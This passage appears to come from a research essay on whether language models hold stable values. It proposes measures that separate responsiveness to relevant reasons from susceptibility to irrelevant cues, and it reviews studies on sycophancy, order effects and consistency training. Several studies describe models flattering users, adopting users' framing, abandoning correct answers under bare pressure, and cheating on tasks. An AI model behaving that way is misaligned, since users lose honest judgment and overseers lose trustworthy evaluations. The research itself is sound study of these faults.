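Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes, allowing ties and changing who ran the study, but the reversals usually persisted. In a later experiment, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced only 10% of them to cyclic preferences. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the riskier bet. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the amount of money at stake. When the researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

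If models' preferences are like this, a rating and a choice may each produce a preference, and neither is truer than the other. The model could still have values. In one study that Slovic reviews, people were asked to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied that choice. Both groups may have cared about lives and money, but the way they were asked changed how much weight they gave to each. A value could be something that people regularly use to construct preferences, even if the resulting preferences vary.

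Whether a language model's preference counts as a value depends on whether different ways of asking lead to the same answer. It matters little that the model computes each answer when someone asks. A calculator also computes 7 × 8 on request, though the answer is settled in advance.

#### Survey answers with no settled view behind them

Some answers may not express even a constructed preference. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that asked the same Americans about policy several times, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side from one survey to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

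Converse found that older answers predicted current ones about as well as recent answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. He concluded that some people had firm opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. This explanation fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business, but less well for the other questions.

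If everyone either has a fixed view or flips a coin, then 13 in 20 people giving the same answer twice implies that 30% have a fixed view, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. But the figure would be the same if everyone had a mild preference and gave their usual answer 77% of the time. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* rejected Converse's conclusion partly for a similar reason, arguing from the same surveys that a person's answers can vary even when they have a real attitude.

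Three rounds of two-way answers can't separate these explanations, since both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer every time. After ten rounds, the predictions would be 30% and 8%. Ten rounds would take almost twenty years with Converse's method, but a researcher can ask a language model the same question ten times in a minute. The results could show whether a model has firm views on a few questions or weak ones on many, but not whether a firm answer comes from a value or from a habit such as always picking the first option.

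Converse also found that people who had raised an issue themselves in an interview gave much more stable answers about it. A model may likewise have values on some subjects and none on others, and a forced choice would hide the difference.

### One system of values, measured imperfectly

These accounts are compatible with several views of language models. The simplest is that a model has one system of values and its answers are noisy measurements of it, just as different thermometer readings under the tongue and under the arm are measurements of one body temperature.

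Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make the most ambitious case for this reading. They define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences behind its judgments across contexts. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten basic values such as security and power. Each model's answers varied around its own average. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other, and about 92% of the gap (measured as a squared distance) came from a difference in averages rather than in spread.

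The models' distance from every country suggests that they are not just reproducing the views of one human population. It is weaker evidence that they have values, because a habit of agreeing with positive statements could also shift a model's averages. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country did. But this compares one system answering repeatedly with many different people, and one person answering repeatedly might look just as consistent.

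The broad stability of models' rankings across writing tasks also supports this reading. For yes-or-no questions, Huang used a formula in which θ is the model's underlying preference and m is the push from the question's form. If a model has one system of values, social pressure should work like m, flipping close calls but not strong preferences, and those strong preferences should be the same in every task. A relevant argument could change θ itself, and the change should carry over when the user moves to another task in the same conversation. If insistence often overturned a strong preference in one task but had no effect on a weak one in another, that would count against this reading.

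### A family of stances

Trhlik and colleagues propose that a model has a separate stance for each context instead of a single system. In the formula, θ would depend on the task. People do something similar when they apply different standards as a parent and as a judge.

Trhlik and colleagues base part of their case on how models are trained. Models learn from news sites, forums, essays and other sources whose authors hold different values, and nothing in that process forces the values into one system. They argue that later training mainly changes the style of a model's answers and leaves much of this variety in place. The models' shared shift toward the Global South in video scripts also fits this explanation, though a shared bias in how that task measures preferences could produce the same shift.

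A theory that allows a new stance for every context could fit any result, so to be useful it has to predict the stance in a context nobody has tested. Trhlik and colleagues suggest how it might do this. Their writing tasks differ in formality, audience and point of view, and they expect other tasks to fall near or between these. For example, a model's preferences when writing a LinkedIn post should then lie between those it shows in a news article and in a Reddit post.

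On this reading, an argument that works in one task may fail in another, and changing the task can change a verdict without any argument. If a user persuades a model in a casual chat to stop preferring the bus line, then asks for a news article about the two projects, much of the original preference could return. If the model had one system of values, a preference changed by a good argument should stay changed, because the argument is still in the conversation.

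### A simulator of many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that a model resembles an improvising actor. Because it has learned to continue text by many kinds of people, at any point it could continue the conversation as any of a range of characters that fit what has come before. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and preferences, but the simulator that produces the characters has none, and no character is its true voice.

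Their clearest illustration is a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start. A model asked to think of an object may not pick one, and may only give answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A model could do the same with values. It might discuss a city's needs for an hour without having a preferred project, and then recommend the bus line in one version of its reply and the library in another.

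Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid the problem in the game by writing down an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models reason before they answer. The paper also deals mainly with models before the training that turns them into chatbots. That training makes one character, a helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. If the assistant is almost always the character speaking, the simulator reading and the single-system reading make nearly the same predictions in everyday use. Their predictions differ when a conversation makes another character more likely.

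Persuasion could then work in two ways. A user might convince the character, or might change which character is speaking. Suppose a conversation so far fits a fair-minded planner with probability 0.8 and a people-pleaser with probability 0.2. The user objects, and the planner would give in 10% of the time and the people-pleaser 90% of the time. If the reply gives in, the probability that the people-pleaser is speaking rises to

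0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the reply holds firm, the chance that the next one concedes falls to 3%, whereas a concession makes another more likely. This could explain why GPT-4.1 was easy to influence before it gave a verdict on a Reddit quarrel and very hard to influence afterwards.

But the simulator reading could also have explained the opposite result, since some characters resist at first and then give in. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers specify the likely characters in advance. They could then check whether a cue about who is speaking changes a verdict more than a good argument does. If the cue works by replacing the character, the change in verdict is not a warranted update, even if the new character gives excellent reasons.

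### Three imagined judges

All three readings treat some kind of stability as evidence. To see what stability alone can prove, imagine three judges comparing a bus line with a library, none of which ever answers at random. One always picks the option listed first, another always picks the bus line, and the third changes its verdict only for relevant reasons. The table shows how often each judge would change its verdict. The new fact in the table is always strong enough to justify a change.

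| Change | Picks the first option | Never changes | Responds to relevant reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question reworded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| User insists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Options swapped | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Decisive new fact | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 25% | 0% | 25% |

A judge that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent under rewording, but its choice doesn't depend on the merits of buses or libraries. Swapping the options would reveal this rule, but it wouldn't reveal every rule that ignores the merits. For example, a judge that chose whichever project came first alphabetically would pick the bus line in both orders.

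The judge that never changes has the best average, but it would still recommend the bus line after learning that an identical route already exists. If it favours the bus line because the line helps people get around, that fact should matter. One could consistently hold that the judge does have a value, because it might care about bus lines for their own sake, but that is a strange thing for a city to want.

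The judge that responds to reasons has the same average as the one with no view, and it changes every time a decisive fact appears. Its verdicts vary because the facts do, while what it cares about stays the same. A simple way to write this is

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is how well a project does in some respect and each w is how much that respect counts. Suppose transport has a weight of 0.6 and access to books has a weight of 0.4. A bus line that scores 8 on transport and 0 on books has a total of 4.8, and a library that scores 0 and 10 has a total of 4.0. If the duplicate route lowers the bus line's transport score to 3, its total falls to 1.8 and the library wins. The verdict has flipped, but both weights are the same as before. A value is closer to a weight than to a verdict, so a high flip rate can be compatible with very stable values.

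### When a consideration counts differently

The formula assumes that a consideration has the same weight in every case. Moral particularists reject this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Jonathan Dancy has done more than anyone to defend a radical version of their view. He argues that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. For example, if a remark would be funny, that is usually a reason to make it. But if the remark is also cruel, the fact that people would laugh may be no reason to make it, or may even be a reason not to.

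The same could be true of city projects. Popularity is normally a reason to fund a project, but it may count against one that is popular because it would keep poorer residents out of a neighbourhood. A judge could be right to give popularity a positive weight in one case and a negative weight in the next, even though this would look incoherent under the formula.

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that such variation may follow rules. "Popularity counts in favour unless it comes from excluding people" is still a principle, though a more complicated one. Dancy answers that the list of exceptions may be endless, and that a good judge doesn't need such a list.

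The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that particularists and generalists agree that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. Otherwise, particularism could excuse any inconsistency, since a model that favoured the bus line in a news article and the library in a video script could always claim that the cases were different. The two sides disagree about what the judge has to know. A generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist might accept any good reason for treating them differently. Some would ask only that a relevant difference exists, even if the judge can't say what it is.

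That last standard is too weak for a model that advises a city. An experienced doctor may sense that two similar patients need different treatment before being able to explain why, but others can check the doctor's record of results. Judgments about which public project is better have no such record, so it is reasonable to expect the model to name the difference.

Naming a difference between two cases isn't enough, because any two cases differ in some way, and a model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer. A researcher can check the explanation by removing the named feature and leaving the rest of the case unchanged. If the model says that it opposed a popular project because the project excluded poorer residents, its verdict should become more favourable when the project includes them. Particularists can accept this check, since it doesn't assume that the feature would matter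 in the same way in other cases.

Having values requires that irrelevant changes make little difference to a judge's verdicts, except when two options are almost tied. Giving the same verdict under most changes is not sufficient, because a judge with no view can do that too. It is also not generally necessary, because a reasonable judge changes its verdict when the facts change and may weigh the same consideration differently in different cases. People with different moral views will sometimes disagree about which changes are irrelevant, as they do about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it.

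## Measures that could separate values from effects of context

The imagined judge that always picks the bus line is perfectly consistent but ignores good reasons to change its verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found a milder version of this problem in a real model. Their training made the model's verdicts more consistent but no better.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

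The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expected that a model rewarded for good moral arguments would also become a better moral judge. They used a larger model to find dilemmas in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic program then checked that a person could carry out either of two duties but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. Training repeated four steps:

1. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, all based on one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.
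2. The same model read the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and chose the better one each time.
3. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The training software adjusted the model to write more arguments like the winners.

The table shows how the model did on separate tests before and after this training.

| Test | What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
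| 680 ambiguous dilemmas | Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| 1,391 requests for advice | Moral sycophancy (siding with the narrator, whichever side is narrating) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The same requests | Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| 709 fables | Correct moral chosen from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Only the first row shows a clear improvement. The researchers trained each version once, but two variants of the training gave the same pattern. The level of framing acceptance is uncertain because Gemma scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model scored 54.3% of the original replies as accepting the user's framing, but its scores also showed an increase after training.

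After training, the model's choices between actions depended less on the order of the options (first row), but this improvement did not carry over to pairs of arguments written by people. Its choice between arguments depended on their order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after.

Putting four example answers in the prompt reduced order flips even further, without any training. With carefully chosen examples, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas, and its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. With random examples, order flips fell to 4.3%, but framing acceptance rose to 81.4%.

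A model's consistency score can improve in this way simply because the model becomes more decisive. Suppose a model has no bias toward either position and gives its usual answer 92% of the time. Two of its answers to the same dilemma will differ in about 15% of cases. If it starts giving its usual answer 97% of the time, they will differ in about 6%. This change would account for most of Gemma's improvement, even if the model still favoured the same option in every dilemma for the same reasons. Gemma did become more decisive, since the share of hedged or indirect replies to requests for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

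Decisiveness could also explain why the model accepted more of the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation during training.

### Training for consistency

Some developers train for consistency directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that training Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way with and without irrelevant cues made it less susceptible to them. Later studies show that the benefit can be narrow and that such training can also make a fault worse.

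Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four training methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In training, a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" always came before the question. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but most of the effect usually disappeared when the hint came after the answer options. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its influence in either model. Earlier tests of these methods had not moved the hint, so they could not have detected this dependence on its position.

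Another of the four methods made Gemma answer "D" to 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that answers "D" regardless of the hint will seem to resist every hint that points to another letter.

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure, which is debatable because a bare hint gives no reason for an answer. A model that can't tell a good hint from a bad one should therefore treat them alike. A model with partial knowledge could do somewhat better, because a correct hint would more often point to an answer it already found plausible.

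In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to have a particular fault. The methods usually made the models less likely to cheat on tasks but increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that appear only under some conditions and reinforces stable ones. For example, suppose a model sides with the user in 70% of its answers, and a developer trains it only on answers that match a second, independent answer to the same question. Both answers side with the user 49% of the time and neither does 9% of the time, so 84% of the training examples (0.49 / 0.58) side with the user, and the training is likely to make the model more sycophantic. However, Africa and Mani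 also found that training on a model's own answers without any selection explained much of the reduction in the less stable faults, so filtering accounts for only part of that reduction.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue in favour of training for consistency, but they distinguish two kinds. If f is the model's answer to an input x, and g is a change to that input, then

invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

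equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Invariance means the answer stays the same, as it should when a user reveals a preference that has no bearing on the question. Equivariance means the answer changes to match a change in the input, as it should when added information shows that the new bus line duplicates an existing route. A model that always answers "bus line" satisfies every invariance but fails this equivariance test. Pres and colleagues recommend also training for accuracy to rule out such trivial solutions. Evaluative judgments often have no agreed answer key, so testing them requires another way to detect a model that never changes its answer.

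### A joint measure

One way to separate values from effects of context is to measure two rates. Let R be the share of judgments that move in the right direction when a researcher adds a relevant reason, and let I be the share that move when the researcher makes an irrelevant change. A judgment counts as moved only if its probability shifts by more than the noise floor.

The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract I from R. Another comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice things such as faint sounds. Its score, d-prime, is

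d′ = Φ⁻¹(R) − Φ⁻¹(I)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A model that responds equally often to relevant and irrelevant changes has a d′ of 0.

The table applies both scores to three invented models.

| Model | R | I | Average flip rate | R − I | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.5% | 0.03 | 0.4 |
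| Pliable | 0.80 | 0.75 | 77.5% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Discerning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40.0% | 0.60 | 1.8 |

For simplicity, the average flip rate counts every movement as a flip. A researcher who wanted the lowest flip rate would choose the stubborn model, which ignores 95% of relevant reasons. The discerning model does clearly better on both joint scores.

The joint scores rank different models second because d′ magnifies differences between rates close to 0 or 1. This makes d′ unreliable for models whose judgments rarely move. If the researcher tested 200 irrelevant changes, the stubborn model's rate of 0.02 would mean that its judgment moved only four times. Two more moves would lower its d′ from 0.4 to 0.2.

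A companion score measures how reluctant a model is to move at all:

c = −[Φ⁻¹(R) + Φ⁻¹(I)] / 2

The stubborn model has a c of 1.8, the discerning one 0.4 and the pliable one −0.8. Training that raises c but not d′ makes a model harder to persuade but no better at telling good reasons from bad.

#### Results for real models

Ma and colleagues measured similar rates on factual questions, and their results illustrate how the scores work. Here R is the share of wrong answers that a model corrected after reading a reference note, and I is the share of right answers that it abandoned when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence. Both rates are averages over four datasets, before any further training. The last two columns are calculated from R and I.

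| Model | R | I | R − I | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −0.10 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −0.10 | −0.3 |

Qwen has the lowest R but by far the best joint scores. The two Llama models gave in to a bare suggestion more often than they used evidence. Some of the notes may have been unhelpful, though. On one dataset, where the notes came from Wikipedia pages, no model corrected more than about 17% of its wrong answers. The two rates are also measured on different questions, R on those the model first got wrong and I on those it first got right.

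Changes in the joint score, R − I, can also reveal harm from training. The score fell by about 21 percentage points on the fact-checking dataset where Llama 3.1 8B lost more in its use of evidence than it gained in resistance.

#### How to get a good score without good judgment

A model could get a high joint score by learning what each kind of input looks like. If every relevant reason in the test is a calm factual sentence and every irrelevant change is an angry complaint, the model only has to respond to tone. A better test would also include angry messages with relevant facts and calm messages with irrelevant ones.

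Testers can also lower I by choosing changes too weak to affect any model. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out that stable answers are weak evidence of robustness unless the changes could plausibly have altered those answers. The researchers therefore took some of their distractions from studies in which similar material had shifted models' verdicts.

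### Who decides which reasons are relevant?

The joint measure requires agreement about which reasons are relevant, but unlike compliance asymmetry, it doesn't require an answer key. Sometimes that agreement is easy to reach. For example, the labels given to options clearly have no moral relevance, but Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could depend heavily on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

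Vivid descriptions are harder to classify. In the FRAGILE benchmark, Hwang and colleagues treated vividness as mere presentation, so they counted a model's response to it as a fault. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer treated vivid suffering as morally relevant because it affects human judgments. The same change could therefore count toward I in one study and toward R in the other.

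The choice of what counts as relevant can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model changes its judgment in response to 70 of 100 clearly relevant reasons, 10 of 100 clearly irrelevant changes and 60 of 100 vivid descriptions. Counting vividness as relevant gives an R of 0.65, an I of 0.10 and a d′ of 1.7, while counting it as irrelevant gives an R of 0.70, an I of 0.35 and a d′ of 0.9.

People's reactions can show which reasons influence them, but not whether those reasons are good. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found that replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a relative, made people 12.2 percentage points more likely to accept breaking a moral rule. Vivid suffering raised the rate by 10.5 points and a clearer statement of the consequences by 8.3. Family ties may justify lending money to a cousin, but not a city official's decision to fund a bus line because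 it passes the cousin's house.

Researchers who want to use morally irrelevant material have to make a moral judgment about what counts as irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about unrelated events, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, since these could excuse someone from ordinary duties.

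Shaw and colleagues found large effects, but the story's mood did not always cause them. In clear-cut dilemmas, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would follow the moral rule by an average of 29.7 percentage points compared with no story. An unpleasant story lowered this probability by at most 9 points in any model compared with a neutral story, so most of Llama's shift probably came from adding a story, whatever its mood. Mood mattered more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's actions. Unpleasant stories made it 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than neutral stories did.

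Researchers could handle disagreement by having people with different moral views classify the reasons before the test. They could then calculate the main score from the reasons that nearly everyone classifies the same way, and report disputed reasons, such as vividness and family ties, separately. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) used a related approach, comparing models' responses with those of the general public and professional philosophers.

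Another option is to ask the model in advance which considerations should count, then test whether its verdicts follow that list. This fits the view that a value is a preference someone endorses on reflection, and it doesn't require people to agree. But a model could pass with a vague list, or one that included the user's approval.

A model can name the right considerations without following them. Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions. The distractions often changed the number of features listed but hardly changed their content. Some of the distractions were stories that Shaw and colleagues had used to shift verdicts. The two studies mostly tested different models, but a model could list the same features with and without a distraction and still weigh them differently in its verdict.

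### The order of opposing arguments

When a model reads the case for the bus line and the case for the library, its verdict should not depend on which it reads last. A researcher can measure this with

order effect = log odds of "bus line" when its argument comes last − log odds of "bus line" when its argument comes first

If the model chooses the bus line 60% of the time in the first condition and 45% in the second, the order effect is 0.61 in log-odds. A value near zero suggests that the model compares the arguments and doesn't just follow the latest one. Measuring the effect of argument order separately from that of option order is important because Gemma became less sensitive to one and more sensitive to the other.

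A test of order effects has to use the same texts in both orders. In a live debate, the second speaker can answer the first, so changing who goes first also changes the arguments. *When Order Matters* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of earlier work. One study it reviews, by Zhang and colleagues, rearranged viewpoints that models had written independently and found that later ones had more influence.

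Context effects may fade during a live debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In early rounds on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned toward whichever party had spoken first. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were usually the same regardless of who had started. Measuring only the first round would have overestimated the effect of speaking order on the outcome.

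A model that ignores both arguments has no order effect, so the order effect needs to be reported alongside R. The average effect can also be near zero even when individual effects are large, because the model may follow the first argument in some cases and the last in others. Reporting the typical size of the effect in each case, regardless of direction and after allowing for noise, avoids this problem.

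### Persistence after a cue is withdrawn

Suppose a model chooses the library 30% of the time, and 70% of the time after a user insists on it. The user then says, "I was wrong to push for the library, so please ignore that." If the insistence gave the model no reason to change its judgment, the probability should return to 30%. If the model instead chooses the library 50% of the time, half of the shift remains.

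A test of whether a model can disregard a withdrawn cue has to take place within one conversation. Starting a new one removes the user's messages from the model's context, so the model will answer as it did at first either way.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, calls the remaining shift the hysteresis gap:

gap = P(suggested answer after withdrawal) − P(suggested answer without any pressure)

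The study repeatedly pressured seven open models to accept wrong answers to factual questions. On difficult exam questions, telling the models to ignore the earlier pressure still left a gap of 0.63 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5 14B.

Shnaidman also tried other remedies on 14 combinations of model and question set. Having the user admit the mistake, adding a stronger instruction to the system prompt, and asking the model to check its answer each restored normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 of the 14. A neutral summary that left out the user's advocacy worked in 11. Deleting the earlier messages, which amounts to starting again, worked in all 14. All the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

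Some evidence suggests that more recent models have similar habits. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 carried behaviour over from earlier turns much as open models did. The effect was strongest for refusals and disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. A tester who changes the subject before repeating the question may therefore underestimate persistence.

#### When a change should persist

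Withdrawing a reason doesn't always mean the verdict should revert to what it was before. The city might have chosen the library both because a donor had offered to pay for it and because the bus line duplicated an existing route. If the donor pulls out, the second reason may still be enough to justify choosing the library.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a simple selection task. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. The researchers first gave one candidate priority, then withdrew it. In half the cases that candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

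Ten open models answered every question correctly before one of the reasons for the answer was withdrawn. When asked to answer immediately afterward, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They often abandoned a conclusion that still held when they lost one reason for it. Brief reasoning raised accuracy to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same and left it almost unchanged, at 91.8%, when the answer should change.

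These models would have looked excellent on a test that included only cases where the verdict should return to the original. A model that never responded to the cue would also have a gap of zero. Researchers therefore need to include some cases where the new verdict should persist and report the size of the original shift.

Changes in people's opinions can last well beyond the conversation that caused them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the UK discussed politics with GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later. This persistence may be reasonable, since nobody had withdrawn the arguments and some of them may have been good.

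### Predicting the choices a model carries out

If a preference is a value, it should help predict what a language model does when its choice has consequences. A researcher could ask the language model to compare many pairs of tasks, fit a utility model to its answers, and then have it choose between new pairs of tasks and carry out the ones it picks. The share of these choices that the utility model predicts correctly measures how well the language model's stated preferences predict its actions.

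The type of question used to collect the stated preferences may matter. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five rewordings of each of its tests. Scores on a standard questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% between rewordings, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. Scenarios seem steadier, but that doesn't show that they better predict what a model does.

Predicting a model's choices from its stated preferences also proves little if a simpler rule works about as well. Suppose stated preferences predict 72% of the choices, but the rule "it picks the shorter task" predicts 71%. The model may just be choosing shorter tasks. Trained refusals of harmful tasks can also inflate the accuracy. A fairer test would use harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty.

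Training can also make a model's stated preferences match its behaviour without creating a value. Pres and colleagues describe changing either the model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour or its behaviour to fit the descriptions. Under the first approach, a model that always picked the first option could learn to say so accurately. It would then have some self-knowledge, but its choices would still not depend on the options' merits.

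### Splitting the variance

The measures so far test one influence at a time. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, compares several at once by estimating how much each contributes to the total variation in a set of scores. Suppose a model rates many city projects from 0 to 10. It rates each one in several writing tasks, with and without a sentence in which the user praises it, and repeats every rating several times. The variation then has these main parts:

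| Source of variation | What a large share would mean |
|---|---|
| Item | The rating depends mostly on the project |
| Context | Some writing tasks raise or lower all the ratings |
| Cue | The user's praise raises all the ratings |
| Item and context together | The ranking of projects differs between tasks |
| Item and cue together | Praise helps some projects more than others |
| What is left | Mostly random variation between repeats |

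If a model has one stable system of values, the item should explain a large share of the variance in its ratings, while the cue and the interaction between item and context should explain small shares. If the model has a separate stance for each task, that interaction would explain a large share. A large share for context alone is less worrying, since a model that rates every project one point higher in a video script still ranks the projects in the same order.

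Repeated ratings are essential because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains, a design with only one run can't separate random noise from the most complex interaction between the other influences. The paper also shows that adding test items can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using too few judges. For the same reason, rating a thousand projects in a single writing task can't show how the ratings would change in a different task.

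Averaging has similar limits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more repeats and wordings reduces the error from those sources, but not the effect of a choice that stays fixed, such as the temperature setting. The wordings must also measure the same thing, so someone has to judge which changes are irrelevant. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls the choice of acceptable prompts a substantive decision, because a paraphrase that adds a criterion is effectively a different test.

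Studies that split the variance in other kinds of scores have found that differences between the items can account for little of it. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance on average. The figure was 74% for sentiment, so the share depends strongly on what the models are scoring.

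Trhlik and colleagues compared how much the choice of model and the writing task affected the emotions and personality traits expressed in five models' writing. Differences between models accounted for 46% to 69% of the variation in five traits, including anger and agreeableness. The writing task accounted for 43% to 72% of the variation in five others, including fear and openness. The researchers say the calibration of the software that classified the traits might explain this pattern. The results also concern the tone of the writing, so they don't show how much the task affects evaluative judgments.

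Choosing items that vary widely in quality can make almost any model look stable. Suppose the writing task changes ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the only other variation comes from the projects. If the projects range from excellent to absurd, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the item share of the variance is 94% (4 / 4.25). If the projects are similar in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the share is 50%. The writing task affects the model equally in both cases, so researchers should report the size of each effect as well as its share.

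A model could also have a large item share without responding to the projects' merits. For example, a model that rated projects by the alphabetical order of their names would have an item share of 100%. A researcher could test for this by changing a project's name, then its cost or the number of people it serves, and checking which changes affect the rating.
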